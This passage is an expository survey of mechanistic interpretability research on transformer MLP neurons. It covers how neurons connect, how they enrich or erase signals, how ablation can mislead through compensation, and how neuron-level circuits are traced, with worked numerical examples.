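To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues scored each weight on effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change when the weight is removed, and helpfulness, which is how much worse they get. The "utions" weight is slightly harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

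Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with the 4.94 nats by which the whole model improves on random guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the error more at every level. The size of a direct weight is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters, but it is still of some use. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights point to the bytes that make up Chinese characters.

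For another feature, the largest weights are a very poor guide to when it is active. It is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also affects it through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. The weight from the newline token is positive but unremarkable. Strongly negative weights from other kinds of whitespace determine where the feature is active. When the surrounding text is code, attention raises the feature's activation on newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights suppress it on everything except newlines.

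Many of the weights in this model are useful, however. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% helped on average, and the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping about 2.4% of the 331 million weights would preserve 90% of that benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Removing the interference would therefore still leave far too much for a person to read, and they suspect the real problem is the choice of features.

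These figures come from a one-layer model, which has no connections from one MLP neuron to another, so they don't measure how many neuron-to-neuron weights are interference. The same cause of interference still applies to those weights, because neurons far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions.

### How many inputs a neuron needs

A direct weight matters more if the earlier neuron's activation varies a lot. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, combine the two into a score for each input to a neuron:

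relevance = (direct weight)² × variance of the earlier neuron's activation

The score is the variance of what one neuron contributes to another's input, measured after dividing each activation by the normalization factor. A constant contribution therefore gets a score of 0.

| Earlier neuron | Direct weight | Standard deviation of activation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
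| Q | 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P has the largest direct weight and the lowest relevance. This kind of score would not have exposed the "utions" weight, because all the weights from "IN" have the same source and therefore the same variance, so the largest weights would still rank highest. Relevance also covers only the later neuron's input, not whether that neuron affects the prediction.

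Knittel and Pfister applied the score to every MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-0.5B and in four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They also treated each dimension of an attention block's output as an input. For each neuron, they kept the most relevant inputs at their true values, replaced the others with their averages, and compared the resulting dot product with the real one.

With 10% of the inputs, the two correlated strongly in every model. With 5%, the result still separated tokens on which the neuron was active from those on which it wasn't, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. AUROC is the chance that a random active token ranks above a random inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5. A random 25% of the inputs gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. Qwen's middle layers did noticeably worse than its early and late ones.

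A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 378,000 inputs, so even 5% of them is nearly 19,000. Most of those are inactive on any given token. Knittel and Pfister also ignored all but the most active 5% of neurons in each earlier layer, which reduces the number to perhaps one or two thousand at a time, and the results barely changed. The connections are selective, but there are still far too many for a person to read as a wiring diagram.

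Sorting also produces some of the apparent sparsity. If the direct weights were random draws from a bell curve and the inputs were independent and equally variable, the top 5% by relevance would still account for 28% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.53 with the real input. Both figures would be higher if some inputs varied more than others. Repeating the test with shuffled write vectors would show how much of the result comes from what the model learned.

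The score underrates neurons that are rarely active. An earlier neuron that reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise silent has a variance of only 0.01, so it ranks far below a neuron with the same direct weight and a variance of 1. Yet when it is active, it may be the main reason the later neuron responds. Leaving it out will barely change averages over ordinary text.

The test on single neurons also kept the normalization factor at its true value and didn't let errors spread. To let them spread, Knittel and Pfister restricted every neuron in every layer at once. At moderate levels of restriction, the models predicted text almost as well as before, whereas cutting a random quarter of the connections made predictions visibly worse. For the smaller GPT-2 models, the method kept its advantage over keeping the most variable inputs until between 10% and 5% of inputs were left. For the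 larger ones it started to lose that advantage at about 15%, and for Qwen between 25% and 15%. The test is harder for Qwen because its neurons are gated and so have two sets of inputs to restrict, but most current models have the same design.

The highest-ranked inputs varied by layer. A disproportionate number came from the layers just before the neuron, a pattern Kearney had expected to see in the weights. Neurons in the first layer depended mostly on the embeddings and needed as little as 1% of their other inputs. In Qwen, neurons relied more on attention, especially in the early and middle layers.

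The results show that a subset of inputs is enough to reproduce a neuron's behaviour, but a different subset might work as well, and Knittel and Pfister describe their percentages as upper bounds. Arora and colleagues instead start from a model's output and use gradients to trace the neurons behind a whole task.

### How surrounding text reaches a neuron

When an attention output is relevant, the next step is to find which earlier tokens it came from. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for part of the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where only attention comes before the neurons and there are no earlier MLPs to account for.

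Gibson concentrated on six of the layer's attention heads, which spread their attention over a long stretch of text, largely regardless of which words are in it. A head's attention weights are exponentials divided by their total. That total normally makes attention hard to analyse, because every token in the text affects it. For these heads, it stays fairly steady from one text to another because it sums over so many tokens. Gibson therefore measured it on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant.

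With the total fixed, each word in the vocabulary makes a constant contribution to each neuron, set by the model's weights. Together, the six heads then compute a weighted average of these contributions over the preceding text. Suppose "colour" contributes 3 to some neuron, "London" 2, "color" −3 and every other word 0, and the heads give each of the last 100 tokens a weight of 0.01. A passage with three uses of "colour" and two of "London" adds 0.13 to the neuron's input, and one with three uses of "color" subtracts 0.09.

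Gibson computed these contributions for all the neurons in the layer and picked out those with large values for at least 20 tokens. Hundreds of these neurons respond to the type of text in the input. Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "favour", "centre", "London" and "NHS", and those that lower it most include "color", "mom", "Texas" and "baseball". Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

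Neuron 704 wasn't active anywhere in the calibration text, so Gibson did find it from the weights. Working from the weights avoids the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the dataset. But someone still has to read the list of tokens and decide what they have in common.

On 1,000 random web texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. This result covers only what the six heads add to each neuron. The neuron's final activation also depends on the current token, which Gibson always set to "the", and on the other heads. The Bible has an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", which changes the total, so the estimates were too low for its passages. A calibration text of the same kind should reduce such errors.

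The two studies of GPT-2's first layer are reasonably compatible. Knittel and Pfister averaged over all 3,072 of its neurons and found that the current token mostly determines what they do, while Gibson looked for the minority that depend on context. Gibson's method is difficult to extend to newer models or later layers. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so a head may favour different words at different distances. In later layers, a token's vector also contains whatever earlier neurons and heads have written to it, so a word no longer makes the same contribution each time it appears.

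## Neurons that amplify, erase or pass on existing information

Neurons in the layers between neuron A and neuron B can respond to what A wrote and change it before B reads it. The angle between such a neuron's read and write vectors shows what kind of change to expect.

### Comparing read and write vectors

For an ordinary neuron, the measure is the cosine between the two vectors:

cos(**r**, **w**) = (**r** · **w**) / (length of **r** × length of **w**)

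A ReLU neuron is active only when the stream points at least partly along **r**. If the cosine is near 1, the neuron adds more of the direction it read (enrichment). If the cosine is near −1, it subtracts that direction (depletion). If the cosine is near 0, it responds to one signal by writing an unrelated one.

In the earlier example, A has an activation of 3, writes along (0.5, 0, 1) and adds 4.5 to the input of B, which reads (1, 0, 1). Suppose neuron C, in a layer between them, reads the direction that A writes. Its activation is 2 and its write vector is (−0.5, 0, −1). Leaving normalization aside:

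- A adds (1.5, 0, 3) to the stream.
- C adds 2 × (−0.5, 0, −1) = (−1, 0, −2), which leaves (0.5, 0, 1).
- B's dot product with what is left is 1.5, down from 4.5.

If C instead had the write vector (0.5, 0, 1) and an activation of 3, it would add a second copy of A's output, and B would receive 9. The direct weight from A to B is the same in both cases, so it overstates A's influence on B if depletion neurons respond to A and understates it if enrichment neurons do.

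A high cosine between a single neuron's input and output weights is better evidence than a high cosine between the weights of two neurons in different layers. The two neurons may never be active on the same text, but a single neuron always reads from the residual stream through its input weights before it writes through its output weights.

### The extra cases that gating creates

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, extended this comparison to gated neurons, which have a gate vector **g** and an in vector **v**. Reversing the signs of both **v** and **w** leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The sign of cos(**g**, **w**) is therefore arbitrary and only its size matters, while the sign of cos(**v**, **w**) separates enrichment from depletion. With a cutoff of 0.5 in either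 direction, this gives six classes:

| cos(**v**, **w**) | Gate vector aligned with write vector | Gate vector not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens one signal when a different signal opens the gate. Suppose **v** and **w** are both (1, 0, 0) and **g** is (0, 1, 0):

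| Stream before | Gate value | In value | Activation | First coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 7.72 |
| (−2, 3, 0) | 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −7.72 |
| (2, −1, 0) | −1 | 2 | −0.54 | 1.46 |

The neuron pushes the first coordinate further from zero when the gate is open, and weakly reduces its magnitude when the gate value is slightly negative. A proportional change neuron instead writes along its gate direction, and the unrelated signal that **v** reads determines how much it adds or subtracts.

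In a stream with thousands of dimensions, cosines above 0.5 don't arise by chance, but 0.5 is a permissive cutoff. At that value, only a quarter of the write vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads. Gerstner and Schütze found very few neurons with cosines close to 1 or −1, and in earlier work on GPT-2 the cosines rarely went beyond about 0.8 in either direction. Even at 0.8, 36% of the squared length lies in other directions. An enrichment neuron may therefore add related information, such as "Dublin" when it reads "Ireland", as well as strengthening what it reads.

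The gate and in vectors of most neurons are nearly perpendicular, but they can still detect the same thing. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these as its gate and in vectors can check for (1, 1) twice. It has a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, whereas a neuron that used (1, 0) for both would respond to half of the plane. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and suggest it explains why conditional neurons are more common than unconditional ones.

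### From enrichment to depletion

One study classified every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with up to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, the median of cos(**v**, **w**) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote along or against a direction they read. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached 50%. More than 80% of these neurons belonged to the conditional enrichment class. The late layers had relatively few such neurons, and those were often proportional change or depletion neurons. The remaining 75% count as orthogonal output, but their cosines did not cluster around zero. Many were on the enrichment side but below the cutoff.

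Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons build up the model's representation of a person, place or thing before the model recalls a fact, and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They didn't test either idea by ablation. The pattern differs in older models without gates. In GPT-2, depletion neurons occur mostly in early layers. In OPT, some early neurons detect particular tokens and then suppress them.

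A neuron's class alone is a poor guide to its behaviour. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when its gate and in vectors both indicate that "well" is already likely. Its strongest positive activation was on "Oh", just before "well". Depletion can also make a word more likely. One conditional depletion neuron is active when the residual stream points away from "these" and towards words such as "nowadays". It then removes the push against "these", which makes sense because "these days" is a plausible continuation.

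The last-layer neuron for "again" has the weights of a depletion neuron, but it reinforces "again" when the word is plausible in context and the gate value is slightly negative. Gerstner and Schütze chose all these examples because they expected them to be readable, and all come from the last few layers.

### An attention head whose output other heads erase

Weights can show that a neuron is able to remove a signal, but not that it does so in practice. The clearest demonstration of removal comes from attention heads. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied a four-layer GELU model with eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It tested a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2021) that some components may specialise in clearing old information from the stream, since far more components write to it than it has dimensions.

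To measure how much of a component's output **b** is present in another vector **a**, they used the projection ratio:

PR(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (**b** · **b**)

In the example with A and C, A wrote **b** = (1.5, 0, 3), and C then added (−1, 0, −2), leaving (0.5, 0, 1). The ratio for what is left is 3.75 / 11.25, or 0.33, so a third of A's output remains. For C's output alone, the ratio is −0.67.

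Janiak and colleagues tracked the output of one first-layer head on 300 samples of training text. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 at the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads consistently wrote against the first head's output. Their combined ratio had a median of −0.907, which means they removed about 91% of that output.

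The researchers tested whether the six heads were responding to the first head's output or writing in the opposite direction by coincidence. They subtracted that output from the vectors that the six heads copy and transform, but left it in the stream. The six heads then mostly stopped writing in the opposite direction, and the ratio after the block was 0.91 instead of 0.12. So the heads had been reading the output and writing its negative. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components can also remove the output.

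Information may remain even when the projection ratio is near zero. A forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* points out that the output may have moved to another subspace. If a component replaced (1.5, 0, 3) with (0, 4, 0), the ratio would be 0, but a later neuron could still recover A's activation from the second coordinate.

None of these studies demonstrates erasure as directly for an MLP neuron. Depletion neurons have suitable weights, and Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2022 that neurons with opposed read and write vectors might delete information under certain conditions. The same intervention would work on a depletion neuron, by subtracting an earlier component's output from what the neuron reads and checking whether it stops removing that output.

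### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output on a particular text by the unembedding matrix to estimate how much the component contributed to each token's logit. For a neuron, the result is W_U **w** scaled by the neuron's activation on that text.

Suppose (1, 0, 1) is a token's unembedding vector instead of B's read vector. Attribution then assigns 4.5 of the token's logit to A and −3 to C. Both numbers are correct as terms in a sum, but if C is active only because A is, A's total effect is to raise the logit by 1.5. Someone who studied either neuron alone would miss this, and would conclude that A strongly promotes the token or that C suppresses it.

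Janiak and colleagues found this pattern in the four-layer model. Across 30 text samples, they compared the first-layer head's apparent contribution to the gap between the model's top two predictions with the contribution of the six heads' erasing output. The correlation was −0.70, and for each unit attributed to the first-layer head, the erasing heads contributed about −0.61 on average.

They also wrote four prompts to expose the error. After one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model favours "bottom" over "top". Attribution assigned a substantial part of that preference to the first-layer head. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the amount attributed to it hardly changed. The same replacement sharply changed the contributions of four other heads that attribution had ranked highly.

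They had picked "bottom" because the head's output consistently pointed towards it, so the prompts concern a nearly constant part of the output. Removing a constant deletes no information about the text. The experiment is good evidence that attribution can mislead, but weaker evidence that the model was freeing space for new information. It also covers only one head in one small model.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

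Some late neurons clearly affect the logits of particular tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted two kinds in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, so the entries of W_U **w** have high kurtosis and a long positive tail. For a suppression neuron, the long tail is negative.

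Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the models, became most common about 85% of the way through, and then declined. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, several times the share in the other two model families.

Lad and colleagues propose that the prediction neurons act as an ensemble, with each neuron contributing a little to the prediction, and that the suppression neurons then sharpen it by removing features that are no longer useful. To test the ensemble idea, they trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than probes on any one of them, and some did better than the model itself. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, though a trained probe may combine them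 differently from the model.

The evidence that suppression neurons sharpen the prediction is less direct. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in the final layers, so these neurons may sometimes reduce overconfidence instead.

A suppression neuron is not necessarily a depletion neuron, because suppression depends only on what a neuron writes, while depletion also depends on what it reads. For example, a neuron that read the signal "question mark expected" and lowered the logits of full stops would suppress tokens without removing that signal. In GPT-2, depletion neurons occur mostly in early layers and suppression neurons are most common in the last ones, so the two groups can't be largely the same. Gerstner and Schütze also found prediction or suppression neurons in all six of their classes.

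These neurons seem to appear in late layers because those layers are close to the output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted them in models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, they tended to be in the final layers, which run only once, but in Ouro, some were in the repeated block.

### Do GPT-2's "knowledge neurons" store knowledge?

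In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" in BERT that appeared to store particular facts. They used integrated gradients, a method that scales a neuron's activation from zero to its real value and adds up the effect on the answer. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the method to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small and concluded that the neurons it finds there adjust how strongly the model follows signals already in the residual stream, rather than storing facts. Balogh calls this routing, which here means controlling a signal, not choosing its path between neurons.

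Balogh first sorted the layer's 3,072 neurons by when they are active together and what they write, and named 27 of them. Five are almost always active on the same tokens and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks, and seven are active on most ordinary text.

The size of these neurons' outputs is a poor guide to their importance. On tokens where one indicator neuron is strongly active, the five common-word neurons account for 54% of the size of the MLP's output, but ablating them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The ten suppressing neurons account for 23%, and ablating them raised perplexity by 1.3%. Ablating the indicator neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so its activity reflects what the layer is doing but doesn't control it.

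The MLP raised the average probability of the correct next token when at most four of the seven neurons active on ordinary text were firing. It slightly lowered that probability when five or more were firing, which was the case on 89% of tokens.

Balogh then ran four experiments on facts:

- **Attribution:** For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh took the 20 neurons with the highest integrated-gradient scores. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the named neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the facts had nothing in common.
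- **Ablation:** Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. Ablating attention heads instead lowered it by 1.4 points.
- **Reading out the answer:** On 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 unnamed neurons and ranked the tokens they promoted. The answer was in the top ten for 18 prompts. For "300,000 km per", "second" ranked first. For a prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.
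- **Transplants:** Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. In five attempts, this never transferred the fact.

The ablation result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these 20 neurons together store the answer. But on average, about 13 of each prompt's top 20 are not among the named neurons. Some of these 13 could support the specific fact, and ablating them together with neurons that push towards "the" would hide their effect. Attribution also ranks influential neurons highly, so a few that affect nearly every prediction would probably recur across prompts.

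The low rankings of correct answers don't rule out that the neurons help produce them. An MLP that raised the score of "Paris" by 2 and left "London" unchanged would help the model choose the right capital, even if it raised thousands of irrelevant tokens by 3, because those tokens could start too far behind to compete. The experiment shows only that the neurons seldom produce the answer alone.

Balogh attributes the factual signal to attention. Attention may deliver the fact to the last token, but the heads could be copying information that middle-layer neurons wrote at earlier tokens. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that middle MLPs promote correct answers, and limits the claim to the final layer. The study covers one model with 124 million parameters, tested mainly on Wikipedia text. None of the other 11 layers had a similar structure. Balogh predicts that larger models will have such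 a structure in their final MLP, but has not tested this.

### The growing residual stream

Normalization makes it hard for a neuron to remove a signal exactly. Suppose a signal has a strength of 10 in the residual stream, and a ReLU neuron reads it and subtracts 5 from it for each unit of activation.

| Root mean square of the stream | Neuron's activation | Amount removed | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
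| 4 | 2.5 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

The neuron removes the right amount only when the residual stream has one particular size, and this size changes from token to token. The six erasing heads in the four-layer model were also imprecise. In a quarter of cases they removed less than 70% of the first head's output, and in another quarter they removed more than 112%.

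A model can also make old information less important by writing new information more strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the length of the residual vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The growth comes at least partly from the weights, since many later MLPs write larger vectors even when every MLP receives random inputs of the same size. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs also grew larger with depth in all 11 models they measured, and peaked in the final layers.

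This weakens old signals even if nothing erases them. If A adds 4.5 to the input of a neuron that reads the stream soon after layer 5, the same output adds only about 0.9 to the input of an equally sensitive neuron at layer 41. For A to have the same influence there, the later neuron needs a longer read vector, or a neuron in between has to read A's signal and write it again at the current scale. An enrichment neuron could do this rewriting and keep the information from fading, but nobody has shown that enrichment neurons exist for this purpose. They are most common in the early-middle layers, while the stream in GPT-2 XL keeps growing well after that.

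The stream doesn't always grow. In some models from EleutherAI, the group that made Pythia, it shrinks over some of the layers. This requires later layers to cancel some of what earlier ones wrote, so the divisor must be fairly predictable. The stream at the start-of-text token in GPT-2 XL also doesn't grow at the steady rate seen at other tokens. It is the same in every text, which makes the divisor easy to predict. Both exceptions fit the idea that a model overshadows old signals when it can't subtract them accurately.

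### How much information stays and how much neurons rewrite

The evidence suggests that transformers both preserve signals and rewrite them. Judging by the weights, up to half of the neurons in some layers write along or against a direction they read, which is good evidence that neurons often act on signals already in the residual stream. But the weights don't show how much of a signal at layer 20 is left over from layer 5 and how much is a copy written in between.

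Information cannot depend entirely on every layer rewriting it for the next. When Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, although removing the first layer ruined the predictions. A signal could survive the loss of a middle layer either because it stays in the residual stream or because several layers copy it in parallel.

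Restricting which earlier outputs each layer receives gives more direct evidence that old outputs matter. If each layer of GPT-2 XL receives only the outputs of the last few layers, the prediction error rises from 3.14 to as much as 9. The error falls most steeply as this window widens from 10 to 25 layers. If neurons refreshed everything important every few layers, a window of 10 should have been enough. However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of wide windows, because a window of 25 does not restrict the first half of this 48-layer model.

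Correlations between layers are less informative. Fernando (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that the coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B are highly correlated from one layer to the next. This is expected if each layer adds a small update to a large sum, and a single neuron's contribution could disappear without changing the correlation much. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps its meaning across most layers. Later components could therefore still use an old signal if it remained, but the finding does not show that it does.

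The evidence is therefore strong that neurons' weights allow them to rewrite existing information, but much weaker that particular information reaches the output this way. The causal demonstration of erasure is in attention heads, not neurons. For enrichment, the missing experiment would hide an early signal from the enrichment neurons while leaving it in the residual stream, then measure how much of it a later neuron still receives.

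## Assigning a function to a neuron whose effect depends on its context

Later neurons and attention heads can copy, strengthen or erase what a neuron writes, so neither its write vector nor a list of the text that activates it is enough to determine how it affects the model's output. Researchers who describe a neuron's function may mean what it detects, what it writes, or what changes in the output when they remove it, and the three can differ.

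### Detecting, writing and changing the output

Suppose a neuron is active on the names of places in Texas, and its write vector promotes the token "Texas". Its effect on the prediction still depends on the prompt:

- After "Dallas is in the state of", removing the neuron lowers the logit of "Texas".
- After "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", removing it lowers the logit of "Austin", because later neurons read the Texas signal and promote the capital.
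- After "The Dallas Cowboys play", removing it may change nothing, because no later component uses the signal.

The neuron detects the same thing and writes in the same direction each time. The "John" neuron, by contrast, responds to two unrelated subjects but writes the same thing for both.

The effect of removing a neuron is also hard to measure. Call the neuron A, and suppose that in the second prompt its write vector overlaps slightly with the unembedding vector for "Austin", which raises that logit by 1.0. A also activates a later neuron, M, which raises the logit by another 2.0. A then has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of 2.0, for a total contribution of 3.0.

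Suppose removing A's signal would lower the "Austin" logit by 3.0 if nothing else changed, but a third component, K, adds 1.5 to that logit only when the signal is missing. Ablating A then lowers the logit by only 1.5, which makes A look half as important as it was. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated for part of the loss. They named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect.

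Holding later components at the outputs they had in the original run separates the paths. If K responds only to A, the results are:

| Held at its original output | Change in the "Austin" logit when A is removed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| K | −3.0 |
| M | +0.5 |
| M and K | −1.0 |

If K is held fixed, the fall equals A's whole contribution to the original prediction. Holding M fixed as well leaves only A's direct effect. Holding only M fixed makes A look harmful, because K still compensates for a loss that M no longer passes on.

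The fall of 1.5 correctly measures how much worse the model does without A, while 3.0 measures how much A contributed when the model ran normally. Researchers need the first number to delete knowledge from a model and the second to explain a prediction. However, holding components fixed puts the model in a state that never occurs naturally, with A missing and K not reacting.

Compensation is also easy to confuse with erasure. If a later component normally subtracts part of A's output, removing A also stops the subtraction, so the measured fall is again smaller than A's direct contribution, even though no backup component has taken over.

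### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Ablating one neuron can also have little effect because several neurons share a function, as in the Eiffel Tower example. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

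To see how the six work together, the researchers removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, keeping only four that are important on a large share of all text. They tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each of the six. For each combination, they used KL divergence to measure how far the model's prediction moved from the original. KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ.

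| Which of the six remain | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| All except the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron recovers most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Because they measured only the predictions, the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining neurons become more active when one is missing, as K does, or were already contributing enough together to produce the behaviour.

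Some groups depend heavily on a single neuron. In a group of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Removing only the six "an" neurons did more damage (a median divergence of 4.99) than removing almost every neuron in the same layers (3.15). Perhaps the other neurons push the prediction elsewhere without the "an" neurons to balance them. If so, the remaining neurons cause part of the damage from an ablation, and the total damage overstates what the removed neurons contributed.

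### Why circuits looked too big in neurons

A circuit is a set of connected components that is enough to carry out a task. For years, most researchers who traced circuits in detail used SAE features, because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far too many components. Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits seemed so large mainly because of what earlier comparisons counted as a neuron.

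Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after the write vectors have been added together. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and writes along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Only one activation is involved, but four output coordinates change by 1 each, and in a real model a single neuron can change thousands. The output space also has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

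*CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of tools for finding circuits, offers both options but defaults to the older one, output coordinates, because they take less compute to score and allow attention and MLPs to be treated the same way. Two researchers can therefore both report a "neuron circuit" while using different definitions of a neuron.

Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The task has four sentence templates, each with a singular and a plural version. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". The score is the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's. For each template, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

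They judged circuits on two measures. For faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and checked how much of the score survived:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, so the ideal value is 0. Suppose the score is 4.0 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, 1.0 for the model without the circuit, and 0 with nothing. Faithfulness is then 0.9, which is good, but completeness is 0.25, because the units outside the circuit still produce a quarter of the full model's score. A circuit that leaves out a backup such as K can therefore have high faithfulness and poor completeness.

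### Estimating each neuron's contribution

Llama 3.1 8B has far too many neurons to ablate one at a time for every task, so researchers estimate the effects with gradients instead. The simplest score for a neuron is

attribution = change in activation × gradient of the score with respect to the activation

where the change is the difference between the two sentences in a pair. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the plural sentence and 1 on the singular one, and each extra unit of activation raises the score by 0.2, its attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

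As with the Jacobian lens, gradients can be badly misleading where a function curves. Swish, for example, has a gradient of 0 at its lowest point, where its value is about −0.28, so a gradient-based method gives no credit to anything that pushed the neuron to that value. Integrated gradients, the method Balogh used on GPT-2, reduces this problem by taking several small steps, but it is slow and can still be noisy in deep models.

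Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the given text. Swish(z) is z multiplied by a sigmoid, and RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant. At Swish's lowest point, RelP therefore attributes the full output of −0.28 to the input. It also holds constant the divisor in normalization and the weights that attention assigns to tokens.

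Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two values. If the values are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient gives a credit of 6 to both, or 12 in total. RelP halves each credit so that they add up to 6. It needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The approximations affect only which neurons the method picks. The researchers measured faithfulness and completeness on the unmodified model.

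### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

With integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. With RelP, the activation circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same pattern held when the researchers had only one sentence from each pair, which is closer to using the method on ordinary text.

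Another advantage of neurons over SAE features is that a circuit made of neurons needs no error term. An SAE never reproduces a model's activations exactly, so circuits made of SAE features often have to include a term for whatever the SAE missed, and that term has no description.

The result is good evidence that neurons are a practical unit for tracing circuits, but weaker evidence that they are the best one, because the main comparison used one published set of SAEs and the task was grammatical agreement in four templates. Neurons may compare less well with transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that earlier work found transcoder circuits to be more compact than neuron circuits of the same quality, and suggests that transcoders merge several neurons into one more meaningful unit. The number of units in a circuit also doesn't show whether a person can understand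 them.

Arora and colleagues also traced connections between neurons. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, which can have up to 500,000 connections between them, and scored each connection in two ways. The first score measured all of one neuron's influence on another, including influence that passes through neurons in between. The second measured only direct influence by holding the neurons in between fixed, just as holding M and K fixed isolates A's direct effect. Circuits built from the second score were more faithful for their size and kept over 80% of the model's performance with about 100,000 connections, which is still far more than anyone could read.

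### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

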